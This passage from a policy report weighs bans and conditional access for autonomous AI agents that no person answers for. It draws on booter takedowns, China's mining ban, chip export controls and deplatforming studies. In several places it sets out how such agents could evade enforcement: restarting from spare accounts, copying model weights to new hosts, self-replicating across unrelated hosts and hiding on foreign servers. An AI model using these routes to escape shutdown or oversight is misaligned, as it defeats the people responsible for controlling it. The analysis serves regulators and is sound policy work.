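Fear of arrest is likely to have much less effect. Almost half of the booters in the first wave stayed closed, and messages from some of their operators show they considered the business too risky. An agent with no operator has no one behind it to deter, and it may not detect that police have acted. Vu and colleagues found automated customers still sending requests to seized booters months later. Deterrence could still work on people who are thinking of launching an agent, and cheap adverts might reach them as they reached potential booter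 customers. But the British adverts could warn people that buying an attack was a crime. If a ban placed duties only on suppliers, launching an agent would remain legal, so adverts would have less to warn people about.

Agents may also return faster than booter operators. The median booter took 19 or 42 hours to return, partly because operators waited to see what the police would do next. An agent with a second account ready could restart in minutes. If it also had to move a model with 30 billion parameters, which takes up about 60 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, the transfer would take eight minutes at one gigabit per second. Identity checks could reverse this advantage, because an agent has no passport to show.

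The hardware is harder to replace than the files, because GPUs are scarcer than the small servers that booters use. The McColo shutdown was effective because supply was concentrated and rebuilding was slow, and these conditions are therefore more likely to hold for agents that run large models. If an agent buys its inference, the concentrated supplier is its model provider rather than its host.

Losing customers would also hurt some agents more than others. An agent that sells writing or code under a recognisable name could lose most of its business when it has to start again with a new account, as the returning booters did. An agent that trades tokens or steals passwords has no customers to lose, so after a takedown it only has to spend the time and money needed to find another machine.

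## What bans on Bitcoin mining and chip exports did to the use of compute

Bitcoin miners and Chinese AI companies depend on compute, as AI agents do, and governments have tried to cut off both. After China banned Bitcoin mining in 2021, many miners moved abroad or kept mining in secret. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and Chinese AI companies have responded by smuggling chips, renting them in other countries or buying Chinese ones.

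### China's mining ban

Bitcoin miners run specialised machines that guess answers to a numerical puzzle, and the first to find a correct answer earns new coins. Analysts usually measure mining power in exahashes per second (EH/s), where one exahash is a billion billion guesses.

Beijing banned all cryptocurrency trading and mining over concerns about financial stability and energy use, according to LexisNexis' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban*. Fortune (2021) reported that mining had accounted for about 1.1% of China's electricity demand and that authorities closed 26 sites in Sichuan province.

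The table combines estimates from the University of Cambridge's Centre for Alternative Finance with later ones from the mining company Luxor.

| Date | China's share of world mining | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | Over 75% | Cambridge |
| April 2021 | 46% | Cambridge |
| July and August 2021, just after the ban | About zero | Cambridge |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | Cambridge |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | Cambridge |
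| October 2025 | 14% | Luxor |
| April 2026 | 12% | Luxor |

China once did most of the world's Bitcoin mining. Its share fell by almost 30 percentage points in the 19 months before the ban, so the ban didn't cause the whole decline. But China's share is now about an eighth, which is about a quarter of what it was just before the ban, so the ban probably had a large and lasting effect on mining within China.

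The ban reduced world mining power only briefly. Mining power fell to 57 EH/s on June 27, 2021, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). By December 21 it was back to 194 EH/s, close to its level before the ban, and in February 2022 it set a record of 248 EH/s. If the recovery was steady, the world lost about nine weeks' worth of mining. That estimate is probably too high because it relies on the figure for June 27. Analysts infer daily mining power from how quickly miners find blocks, and a single day's figure can be misleadingly low.

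The United States gained most, going from 26 EH/s in June 2021 to 71 EH/s in January 2022, although its mining was already growing quickly before the ban. Kazakhstan had 18% of the world total by August 2021, but then its power grid began to fail, and the government raised taxes on miners and cracked down on unregistered ones. Russia's mining power fell from 13.6 to 8.7 EH/s between August and January, even though the country was close to China and had plenty of energy. The Cambridge centre suggests that the Russian central bank's campaign to outlaw mining may have put investors off.

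Bitcoin's design helped mining recover. The software pays out new coins at a roughly fixed rate however many machines are running, so when Chinese miners switched off, the remaining miners soon earned more. Agents have no guaranteed payout to share. Still, if a ban removed half the agents selling blog posts, the rest would have fewer competitors and might earn enough to pay for a more expensive host.

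### Why estimates of location can mislead

Most miners join pools, which combine their computing power and share the rewards. Nobody counts mining machines directly, so the Cambridge centre uses location data from several large pools. These data are based on the internet address from which a miner connects, so a miner who uses a virtual private network (VPN) or another relay appears to be where the relay is. In January 2022 the data showed 3% of world mining in Germany and 2% in Ireland, although the centre knew of no significant mining in either country.

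China's sudden return, from about zero in August 2021 to 30 EH/s in September, is hard to believe for the same reason: miners could hardly have found or built that many hidden sites in a month. The centre thinks it more likely that many miners never stopped, but hid behind foreign relays while the ban was new and later switched to Chinese relays, which are faster and so slightly more profitable. If all 30 EH/s had been running throughout, China's real share in August would have been about 25%. A government that checked the figures after two months would have concluded that the ban had worked completely.

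Sales of mining machines, which can be measured without internet addresses, also suggest that mining in China has revived. Canaan, one of the largest manufacturers, earned 2.8% of its revenue in China in 2022 and 30.3% in 2024, according to Coinspeaker's *China’s Underground Bitcoin Mining Rebounds to 14% of Global Hashrate Despite Ban*. Some of Canaan's customers may have bought machines in China and used them elsewhere, but the sales make it hard to dismiss the revival as an error in the location data. Much of the new mining is in Xinjiang, which has cheap electricity that it cannot send to other provinces.

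The authorities still act from time to time. *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) reports that shutdowns in Xinjiang in December 2025 took about 13% of China's mining capacity offline. The fall in Bitcoin's price had a larger effect. The price halved between October 2025 and February 2026, and Philpot estimates that this idled 252 EH/s of older machines worldwide, about twice China's entire mining capacity. Miners who hide from the police still switch off their machines when they lose money, and an agent that pays its own bills may do the same.

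### How Chinese companies got around the chip controls

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and the Commerce Department tightened the controls a year later. Researchers compare the sources of China's compute in H100-equivalents, which they calculate by dividing a chip's peak computing speed by that of Nvidia's H100.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates how much compute Chinese companies had from each source. Most of the figures run to the end of 2025.

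| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1.3 million |
| Chips made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Smuggled and rented chips together make up just over half of the total, though *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) puts them at almost half.

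Estimates of chip smuggling are rough. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two methods. The first adds up the missing chips reported in indictments and news stories, almost 300,000 in total, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The second multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by how much each probably sells. The estimate depends heavily on the share of cases that come to light, which Epoch AI assumes could be anywhere from 10% to 80%.

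Renting chips abroad was simpler and, until recently, generally legal. A customer in Shenzhen could use chips in a Malaysian data centre without importing them. Chinese technology companies lease about 65% of the data-centre capacity in Johor, a Malaysian state next to Singapore, according to *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (The Korea Times, 2026). Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips.

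The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) says that remote access could raise China's available compute by at least 60% in 2026. This assumes that Chinese companies rent 670,000 H100-equivalents, the lower estimate in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026), which King derived from press reports of particular deals. The upper estimate, 9 million, is roughly all the compute that was commercially available to rent worldwide. King thinks the real number is probably close to the lower estimate.

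The percentage also depends on how much compute China has without renting. An increase of 60% implies a base of about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, but ChinaTalk's figures for imported, smuggled and domestic chips add up to 1.8 million. On that base, the same rentals would add 37%. At either percentage, renting was a very large substitute that the ban on shipping chips left open. A ban on renting servers to agents would leave a similar substitute if it didn't cover companies that sell access to models.

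The Remote Access Security Act is still a bill, but the US rule on overseas data centres that took effect on November 19, 2026 addresses this gap. Exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will supply a Chinese company with computing power equivalent to more than about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). They must also keep records of how the data centre checks its customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, exporters must treat that as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. A ban on unaffiliated agents could treat a reseller's silence about its customers the same way.

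### Did the controls hold China back?

The chip export controls have probably left China with much less computing capacity than it would otherwise have. Before the controls began, Nvidia had about 90% of the Chinese market for AI chips. According to Epoch AI, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips, and that share had been falling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the largest American one. Insiders quoted in Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* say that clusters built from smuggled hardware fall far short of what Chinese companies need for training.

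The time Chinese developers have lost is harder to measure. Chinese open-weight models were three to six months behind the best American ones in September 2026, and the gap could grow to nine months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. That is a modest delay for companies with so much less compute. A source told Reuters that Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

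The same report says that another developer, Z.AI, has already missed its planned release date. But part of that delay is due to American companies making it harder to train other models on their models' outputs, a practice called distillation. The new rule was only weeks old, so these reports are mostly forecasts of its effects. Some existing rental contracts can also continue without a licence until February 2027.

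Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long argued that the export controls strengthen Chinese chipmakers by protecting them from American competition. Huawei expects its revenue from AI chips to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Huawei's next chip should be ready three quarters earlier than planned. DeepSeek is reportedly training its next flagship model on Huawei hardware, and success would be a strong sign of progress. WireScreen's *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence* reports that Chinese companies made 41% of the AI server chips shipped in China in 2025.

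These figures show that demand for Chinese chips has grown, but the controls are not the only cause. China's government was promoting domestic chips anyway, and in 2025 it restricted imports of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, after Washington had allowed sales to resume. Supply is still small. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it cannot get enough of the fast memory that AI chips need, which American controls also restrict. So the controls have probably given Huawei more customers while limiting how many of them it can supply.

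Scarcity may also have led to more efficient models, which matters more for agents. Kyle Chan, a Brookings Institution researcher, told Congress that the export controls deny Chinese companies scale and push them to use compute more efficiently (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, 2026). Many Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can benefit from that efficiency, including someone running an agent on one cheap GPU. Limits on large users could therefore help small ones do without large amounts of compute.

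### Where agents differ from miners and chip buyers

| | Bitcoin mining | AI chips for China | A small agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the equipment | Miners can ship machines abroad | Smugglers need intermediaries, but renting moves nothing | Copies its files to another machine |
| Electricity | Reveals large sites, less often small ones | Large clusters need many megawatts | Less than an ordinary home |
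| Suppliers | Three Chinese firms make most machines | Nvidia dominates | Thousands of hosts |
| Other governments | Some welcomed miners, at least at first | Some cooperate, but with limits | Little reason yet to help or resist |

Having few suppliers helps a ban only if the ban applies to them. Bitmain, MicroBT and Canaan make most mining machines, according to Bitcoinist's *China's Bitcoin Mining Isn't Dead*. All three are Chinese, but China banned mining without stopping them from selling the machines. The United States limited the scale of computing more successfully because it restricted the few companies that make the best chips. An agent that runs a small open-weight model doesn't need those chips, so controls on Nvidia would affect it much less.

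Other governments rarely cooperate fully. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said in November 2026 that "we do not enforce America's export controls", although he doesn't want companies to use Singapore to evade them. Selling restricted chips isn't illegal in China, so smugglers can find customers there openly. Data centres also bring investment, so host countries have a reason to accept Chinese tenants. A few unaffiliated AI agents would bring in almost no investment, so a government would lose little by banning them but would also have little reason to spend money looking for them.

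### What electricity can reveal

Large computing sites are hard to hide because they need power, cooling and space. Those needs can expose false claims about where equipment went. Prosecutors say that people linked to the server maker Super Micro diverted about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through a company that Grunewald identifies as OBON, in Bangkok. The servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts, and Thailand's data centres have only a few hundred in total. An investigator who compared the order with the available power could have seen that something was wrong without tracking the chips.

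Equipment counts can be inconclusive. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rented chips to Alibaba, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025. When Nvidia audited the company, about 50,000 were missing. Nvidia later said it had found substantially all of them in other warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. Malaysia now plans to make data centres report both their GPU imports and their power use, which would let officials check one figure against the other.

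Bitcoin mining continues on a large scale in China despite these clues. Philpot puts the efficiency of modern machines at 14 to 17 joules per trillion guesses. At 17 joules, the roughly 120 EH/s still running in China would draw about 2 gigawatts, some 20 times as much as the Super Micro servers. Miners can use off-grid power and spread their machines over many small sites. But a visible site helps enforcement only if someone nearby wants to act, and with so much electricity involved, some local officials and power companies probably know about the mining and tolerate it.

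An agent running on a gaming card at 350 watts uses less than a third as much power as an average American home. No electricity company would notice it, nor would anyone notice 1,000 such agents in 1,000 homes. It would take nearly 6 million of these cards to draw as much power as China's hidden miners. An agent on a small rented server is even less visible, because its electricity use is mixed in with that of the data centre's other customers.

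By contrast, 10,000 agents with one data-centre GPU each would need about 12.5 megawatts, based on the roughly 1.25 kilowatts per chip implied by the Super Micro figures. They would also need far more GPUs than the few hundred on Akash. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute, so a growing population of agents would find it increasingly hard to avoid them.

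Investigators still could not tell from power records who was using the chips. A data centre full of unaffiliated agents looks the same from outside as one full of customer-service bots, just as a Malaysian data centre looks the same whether its tenants are Chinese or Malaysian. Investigators can use power records to find undeclared equipment, but they would need customer records to find agents in an ordinary data centre.

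The American rule's limit applies to linked data centres that share work, as well as to individual sites, so a company can't escape it by splitting a job between two buildings. A ban on agents could find growing populations in a similar way, by adding up the computing linked to one operator, wallet or family of copies. If each copy had its own H100 and the family grew by a net 5% a day, as in the earlier example, a single agent would become more than 750 in about four and a half months.

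But if those copies rented from 100 unrelated hosts, each host would see only seven or eight, so a regulator would have to combine the hosts' reports to see the total. A model provider could more easily count the copies that bought inference from it, if it could link their accounts.

A ban that works in one region could also make compute easier to get in another. The November rule has left data centres in Asia with more capacity than they can rent out, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Tom's Hardware. An operator that has lost a large Chinese tenant may ask new customers fewer questions in order to rent out its idle machines.

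## What happened when online groups lost their platforms and hosts

Lawful companies have stopped serving whole groups several times, including a harassment forum, a social network and some Reddit communities. Researchers have counted how many members moved elsewhere and how many gave up. In 2018 the United States also made websites liable for hosting prostitution adverts.

### Kiwi Farms

Kiwi Farms is a forum known for harassment campaigns against feminists, gay rights campaigners and transgender, disabled and autistic people. In August 2022 a member falsely told police in Ontario that a Canadian trans activist had committed murders and was planning more. The activist then started a campaign to make technology companies stop serving the forum. Vu, Hutchings and Anderson (2023) measured what followed in *No Easy Way Out*, using more than 10 million forum posts, messages from the forum's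 Telegram channels, and estimates of web traffic.

Hundreds of server rental companies banned the forum Kiwi Farms between 2014 and 2019, and Visa, Mastercard and PayPal did so in 2016. The forum kept growing, presumably because it could always find another host. This suggests that a hosting ban may not work well if many suppliers obey it but some don't.

In 2022, companies refused to serve the forum within weeks of each other, including some that are harder to replace. The forum needed protection against floods of traffic like those booters sell, and large networks to carry its data.

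| Date in 2022 | Who withdrew | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| September 3 | Cloudflare, which protected the forum from attacks | Activity fell by about 20%, and the forum stayed up at a Russian address |
| September 5 | DDoS-Guard, a Russian competitor | The Russian address went down and activity fell much further |
| September 15 | DiamWall, a third protection company, and the provider of another address | All addresses were down by September 18, and the forum was silent for a week |
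| October 23 | Zayo, one of about 15 top-level internet networks | The forum was silent for another week |

The owner moved the forum to a hosting company he had founded, built his own filter against attacks and routed traffic through other networks. The forum was back by October 30 and had no further serious downtime that year, except for one network block in December. But posts, active users and traffic were all about half their previous levels.

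It is unclear how long that reduction lasted, because the detailed counts stop in December 2022. The forum had further outages after that, and from May to July 2023 it ran mainly on the dark web, which people can reach only with special software. There are also no figures on whether its members harassed fewer people offline.

Vu and colleagues report that about 87% of casual users left, as did half of the core members, the 9% of users who had written 80% of the posts. Both figures probably overstate the effect of the shutdown, because they cover everyone who had posted since 2013, and some of those counted as leaving in 2022 must have stopped posting years earlier. Daily activity, which fell by half, is a better measure.

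Some of the discussion moved to Telegram while Kiwi Farms was down. At times in October and November, the forum and its Telegram channels together had more messages than the forum alone had before the campaign. Most people returned once the forum was stable, and activity on its main rival did not change significantly. The publicity also attracted newcomers. Worldwide searches for Kiwi Farms rose sevenfold after Cloudflare withdrew, and almost 1,500 new users had posted by the end of the year. Their posts were unusually hostile for the first few weeks.

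The forum's opponents lost interest before its owner did. The campaign produced almost 900 tweets on its busiest early day, but fewer than 100 a day within a few weeks. In May 2023 Harica, one of only two authorities that issue security certificates for dark-web sites, announced that it would revoke the forum's certificates. It received threats, as well as a polite message about how few alternatives the forum had, and the next day it postponed the decision. A supplier with few competitors can do the most damage by refusing a customer, which may also make it reluctant to refuse.

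Vu and colleagues doubt that a government could do better by getting court orders against companies one at a time, since each step would take months instead of hours. A general ban on hosting unaffiliated agents would avoid some of that delay because it would bind every domestic host at once. But hosts would find these agents harder to recognise than Kiwi Farms, whose name the companies that dropped it knew and whose address they could look up.

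### Parler

Parler was a social network with about 2.3 million daily users, associated with conspiracy theorists and the far right. Amazon stopped hosting it on January 11, 2021, five days after the attack on the US Capitol. It stayed offline until February 25, when it relaunched with another host.

In *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media*, Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2023) tracked Parler users' activity on other sites, using data from people paid to let a research company monitor their computers or phones. They compared 344 Parler users with 652 similar people who had used other fringe sites, such as Gab and Rumble, but had spent little or no time on Parler. If political news affected both groups equally, any difference in how their habits changed would be due to Parler's shutdown.

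The chance that a Parler user visited Parler on a given day fell by 7.4 percentage points on computers and 17.6 points on phones. Their chance of visiting another fringe site rose by 10.9 points on computers and 15.9 points on phones. Overall activity on fringe sites, including Parler, did not change significantly. The sample is too small to rule out a modest fall, but the results clearly rule out the near-total success that Parler's traffic alone would have suggested.

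Unlike most studies of bans, this one counts people who only read or watch. A study of public posts would miss someone who had stopped writing on Parler and started watching videos on Rumble. Similarly, an evaluator who tracked only the public activity of known agents would miss any that stayed active out of public view.

Amazon's refusal to host Parler kept it offline for more than six weeks, much longer than Kiwi Farms was down, but Parler's users already had other places to go. The effect of a ban on an agent also depends on how many acceptable alternatives are available when it loses its host.

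### Banned communities on Reddit

*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) examined two Reddit communities whose leaders set up their own websites. Reddit banned r/Incels, a community of men who blamed their looks for their lack of relationships, in November 2017. In February 2020 it stopped most members of r/The_Donald, a community of Trump supporters, from posting. The study compared each community's 120 days on Reddit before the measure with its 120 days on the new site afterwards, leaving out about two weeks on either side of the move.

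| | r/The_Donald | r/Incels |
|---|---|---|
| Daily posts | −55% | −73% |
| New users per day | 78 fewer | 215 fewer |
| Posts per active user | +31% | +123% |
| Share of posts about favourite targets that were toxic | +42% | No significant change |

A computer model rated how toxic each post was. The last row covers only posts that mentioned the group's favourite targets, such as Democrats or women.

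Posts per user rose after the bans because the less active members did not move to the new site. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues looked at people who used the same name on both sites and found that they had been unusually active on Reddit and posted less after moving.

The increase in toxicity had a different cause. Among the r/The_Donald members who could be matched by name, the share of toxic posts rose by about 32%, so the same people had become more hostile. One possible reason is that Reddit's moderators could no longer remove such posts. In the community as a whole, the study's estimates imply that an initial increase of 0.9 percentage points had shrunk to about 0.2 points after four months, although the matched members showed no clear decline.

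Some groups rebuild better than others. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* (2023) studied people who moved from Reddit to Voat, a similar site. The bans made all the groups smaller and less active, but members of conspiracy communities were more likely to abandon Reddit altogether, and many found their old contacts again on Voat. A small number of dedicated people built much of the new community.

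A ban can also push some people out of a movement. After r/Incels closed, many of its members gathered in another Reddit community, r/Braincels, until Reddit banned that too. *Does Content Moderation Lead Users Away from Fringe Movements?* (2025) found that after the second ban, activity rose by an estimated 88% in a community for people trying to leave such groups. However, only about 46 more people than expected moved there.

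### Backpage and FOSTA

Backpage was the largest American website for prostitution adverts. A Senate investigation in 2017 found that it had knowingly hosted adverts for victims of sex trafficking, meaning children or people forced into prostitution. Craigslist, a competitor, closed its personal ads section on March 23, 2018. Federal authorities seized Backpage on April 6, and FOSTA became law five days later. The law made it a crime to run a website with the intent to promote prostitution, and removed the legal protection of sites that knowingly helped sex traffickers.

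Online sex advertising rebounded within months of Backpage's closure. Demand for prostitutes had fallen by 67% immediately after the site closed, according to research by the software company childsafe.ai reported in Lincoln Daily News' *Report gives glimpse into murky world of U.S. prostitution in post-Backpage era*. CSCE's *The Backpage.com Bust*, from a US government commission on human rights in Europe, lists a 62% reduction in online sex advertising among the law's biggest victories. But by the autumn, leading escort sites were carrying about 146,000 adverts a day, according to Associated Press' *Online sex ads rebound, months after shutdown of Backpage*.

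Zeng, Smith and Danaher (2022), in *Internet Governance Through Site Shutdowns*, estimated how much of the trade had moved. They compared 153 cities, expecting the closures to have the largest effect where people had relied most on Backpage and Craigslist. For each advert that disappeared from those two sites, an average of 0.4 appeared on other sites over the following months. By the seventh month the figure was 0.73 and still rising.

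More than three-quarters of the new adverts were on foreign sites, which were just as easy for American customers to use. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports in *Sex Trafficking* (2021) that many American operators also moved their servers, hosting and domain registrations to countries where prostitution is legal. GAO couldn't separate the effect of the seizure from that of the law, because the two came only five days apart.

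The move made trafficking cases harder to investigate. The FBI reported in 2019 that its ability to identify and locate trafficking victims and perpetrators had fallen significantly. Investigators knew Backpage well, and the company generally answered legal requests for information. Foreign sites may not answer, and a formal request through another government can take months or years. GAO gives no count of the cases police lost this way, so the size of the effect is unknown.

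Zeng and colleagues found no significant change in reported sex trafficking, prostitution arrests, murders of women or rapes. But reports are a poor measure of trafficking, and the murder and rape figures cover the whole population, so harm to sex workers could easily go undetected. Hacking//Hustling's *Erased*, a study led by sex workers, drew on evidence from people who worked online and on the street. It describes sex workers' claims that the law exposed them to more violence and took away tools they had used to stay safe. In a 2024 letter, Senator Warren's office asked for more research, noting that the evidence was limited but that early findings were consistent with these claims.

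The law's broad and confusing terms also led companies to close or restrict services that had little or nothing to do with trafficking, according to Brookings' *The politics of Section 230 reform*. Yet by March 2021 prosecutors had brought only one case under the law's provision for aggravated offences. Cautious companies may have changed their behaviour more than the intended targets did, and a vague ban on hosting agents could have the same result.

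### A smaller group that is harder to watch

These cases suggest that a ban can shrink a group while making the rest of it harder to observe, and sometimes more extreme. Suppose, for example, that 100 unaffiliated agents run on domestic hosts, and investigators can trace 60 of them because the hosts answer their requests. After a ban, 50 agents remain, all on foreign hosts, and investigators can trace only 5. The total has halved, but the number investigators can't trace has risen from 40 to 45. If they could still trace only 5, that number would fall below 40 only if the ban left 44 or fewer agents.

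The evidence on extremism is mixed. *The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media* cites research showing that people banned from Twitter and Reddit became more active and more toxic after joining Gab. In the two Reddit communities, the members who moved posted less than before, and only one group became clearly more toxic. According to *Impact of Stricter Content Moderation on Parler's Users' Discourse* (2023), Parler's users became less toxic when the site later tightened its rules, but they shared more links to questionable sources.

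Defenders of bans reply that a hostile group can do less harm if few people hear from it or join it. The figures for r/The_Donald support them. After the move, posts fell by 55%, while the toxic share of posts about the group's favourite targets rose by 42%. If posts about those targets had remained the same share of all posts, the number of toxic ones would have fallen by about 36% (0.45 × 1.42 = 0.64). The real fall was probably larger, because members mentioned those targets less often after the move. But Horta Ribeiro and colleagues caution that nobody knows how posts translate into harm offline, and a few very dangerous members could matter more than thousands of unpleasant posts.

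Thomas and Wahedi (2023), in *Disrupting hate*, studied how the wider audience of several hate organisations behaved after Facebook removed the organisations' leading members. Facebook did this in six operations, removing a few hundred accounts in each. Followers had seen an average of 4.9 hateful items per day, and they saw almost half an item less after the removals. The closest followers at first saw and posted more hateful content, but this reversed within two months. Both researchers worked for Facebook's owner, Meta, and they could not see what the followers did on other sites.

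Studies that look beyond one platform give some support to the same argument. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) found that deplatformed influencers lost attention across the internet. A famous person may be easier to cut off from an audience than a group like Parler's users, who could find similar material on many other sites.

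Horta Ribeiro and colleagues argue that a platform that is going to ban a community should do so early, because the successor community will start with fewer members. The case for acting early may be stronger for AI agents that copy themselves, since each surviving copy can make more copies.

### Which effects depend on people

Many of the reductions happened because the bans disrupted people's habits. Casual users of Kiwi Farms had to look for a new address every few days, and many didn't bother. An agent programmed to keep applying to hosts won't get bored and will continue until it runs out of money or time, so inconvenience alone probably won't halve the number of such agents.

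Recruitment also works differently. Some people launch agents after reading about them, but the agents themselves don't join a community because they saw a link. A ban could reduce launches by making agent projects less visible, but it could also draw attention to them, as Cloudflare's announcement did for Kiwi Farms.

Grievance has no clear equivalent in software. An agent that loses its host has no friends to defend and no reason to hate the regulator, although its builder might have one. It also can't change its mind and join a recovery community. But the remaining agents could be more harmful on average, because a ban removes some kinds more easily than others. Suppose 90 of 100 agents sell blog posts and 10 commit fraud. If a ban stops 60 of the sellers but only one of the fraudsters, the share committing fraud rises from 10% to 23%, even though no agent has changed its behaviour.

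Moving to another host doesn't depend on human psychology. The skilled and stubborn owner of Kiwi Farms moved the site by hand, but an agent with copies of itself can move automatically.

Agents can also be harder to block than a forum. Kiwi Farms needed a public address that thousands of people could find, and networks such as Zayo could block that address. An agent that only sends requests to other services can share an address with a host's ordinary customers, so a network that blocked the address would cut off those customers too.

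The loss of visibility applies almost completely to AI agents too, because a foreign host can ignore a request for an agent's payment records just as a foreign escort site can ignore one for a customer's.

Companies would also cooperate unevenly, whether their customers were people or agents. Cloudflare took 12 days to drop Kiwi Farms after the campaign began, Harica reversed its decision within a day, and other companies kept the forum connected throughout. A legal duty would make domestic hosts, but not foreign ones, act more consistently than they did under public pressure, and it would still bind them after news coverage faded.

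## Choosing between a ban and access on conditions

A government worried about unaffiliated agents has four options. It can rely only on ordinary laws against fraud and hacking. It can impose a total ban, which requires hosts and model providers to refuse every agent for which no person is answerable. It can ban only the agents that use more than a set amount of compute. Or it can allow access on conditions, so that suppliers may serve an agent that is registered, insured or backed by a sponsor who is liable for the damage it does.

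No government is known to have tried any of the last three on AI agents, so the table contains judgements, not measurements.

| Policy | Agents stopped | Agents kept in view | Burden on lawful users | Dependence on foreign cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special rule | Those that run out of money or break other laws | Many stay with lawful hosts, but nobody looks for them | None added | Low |
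| Total ban | Most of those that need a domestic host and have nobody to front for them | Few | High | High |
| Ban above a compute limit | Large operations | Small ones, if hosts keep records | Low | Moderate, since few companies own most GPUs |
| Access on conditions | Those that can't or don't qualify | Those that qualify | High, unless it covers only some sectors | High, but easier to obtain |

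A compute limit would have to count the machines and inference an agent uses, because limits on training miss agents almost entirely. Suppose the limit were ten GPUs for an agent and all its copies. If they started with one GPU and their use grew by 5% a day, they would reach the limit in about 47 days, while the group was still small. Few ordinary customers would notice the rule. But it could miss copies spread across unrelated hosts, and it would not stop a dangerous agent that needs only one machine.

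### Registration

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) sets out the most detailed scheme for access on conditions. It proposes a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", which AI agents would run and identifiable humans would own. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts and be sued.

A public register would record each A-corp's owners and public cryptographic key. When an agent wanted to rent a server, it would sign the request with the matching private key, and the host would check the signature against the register in a fraction of a second. The agent holding the main key could give its copies limited permissions, for example to spend up to $100. A victim could then trace a copy's actions to the company and its owners, even if the copy no longer existed.

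Arbel and colleagues don't expect voluntary registration to be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle, for example, has no chance to check its credentials beforehand. Some agents would present false credentials, and some sellers would prefer not to know whom they were serving. Arbel and colleagues therefore want the law to require agents to register and businesses to check that they have, with penalties that might include joint liability for businesses that don't check. They write that this would leave "little room for unaffiliated AIs" in legitimate business.

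The scheme is thus a ban on unaffiliated agents that states how they can gain access. A total ban would also admit an agent that found a person to answer for it, so the two policies are more similar than they sound. They differ more if the conditions also admit an agent that has insurance or a deposit but no owner.

Arbel and colleagues say that people acting for themselves would face no new identity checks. That seems hard to achieve, because an unregistered agent can sign up as if it were a person, so the host would have to check people too. A lighter version that covered only areas such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure would spare most hosts, but an unregistered agent could still rent a server and sell blog posts or send spam.

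Some of the technical standards may emerge anyway, since the guidance proposed in the Stop Rogue AI Act would cover tracking agents and verifying who built them (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). The legal rules are less developed. Senator Warner's bill has its own registration scheme but does not settle when an agent can legally bind its user (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

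### Insurance and liable sponsors

A register shows who owns an agent, but not whether the owner can pay for damage. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, at least at first, because it would encourage people to register. An owner who put $500 into an A-corp would normally lose no more than $500, even if the agent caused $100,000 of damage. Courts could make an owner pay more if the owner had underfunded the company, used it for fraud or ordered the wrongdoing. But lawsuits are slow, and the owner may have no other money.

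Compulsory insurance would give victims a better chance of payment. It could also separate safer agents from riskier ones. Suppose an agent has a 1% annual chance of causing $100,000 of damage, and the insurer adds 30% to the expected loss. The premium would be $1,300 a year, or about $3.56 a day. The agent in the earlier example could pay that out of its $5 daily surplus. If the chance were 2%, the premium would be $7.12 a day and the agent would lose money.

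Insurers would struggle to set these prices, because nobody has a record of losses caused by unaffiliated agents. Copies of an agent also share its faults, so one error could produce hundreds of claims at once. And liability policies commonly exclude deliberate crimes, which are among the harms a ban is meant to prevent. A cash deposit avoids the pricing problem, but it favours agents with savings, regardless of how they earned them.

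Besides paying damages, a liable sponsor could watch the agent and shut it down, since they stand to lose money. The bill from Senators Hawley and Murphy applies similar reasoning to hacking. It would also let federal and state attorneys general sue to stop an agent's operator or developer, according to MeriTalk. Sponsorship only works if the sponsor has something to lose and courts can reach them. A nominee with no assets could meet the requirement on paper but would have no financial reason to supervise the agent, so the law would have to require proof of funds.

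### The case for a ban

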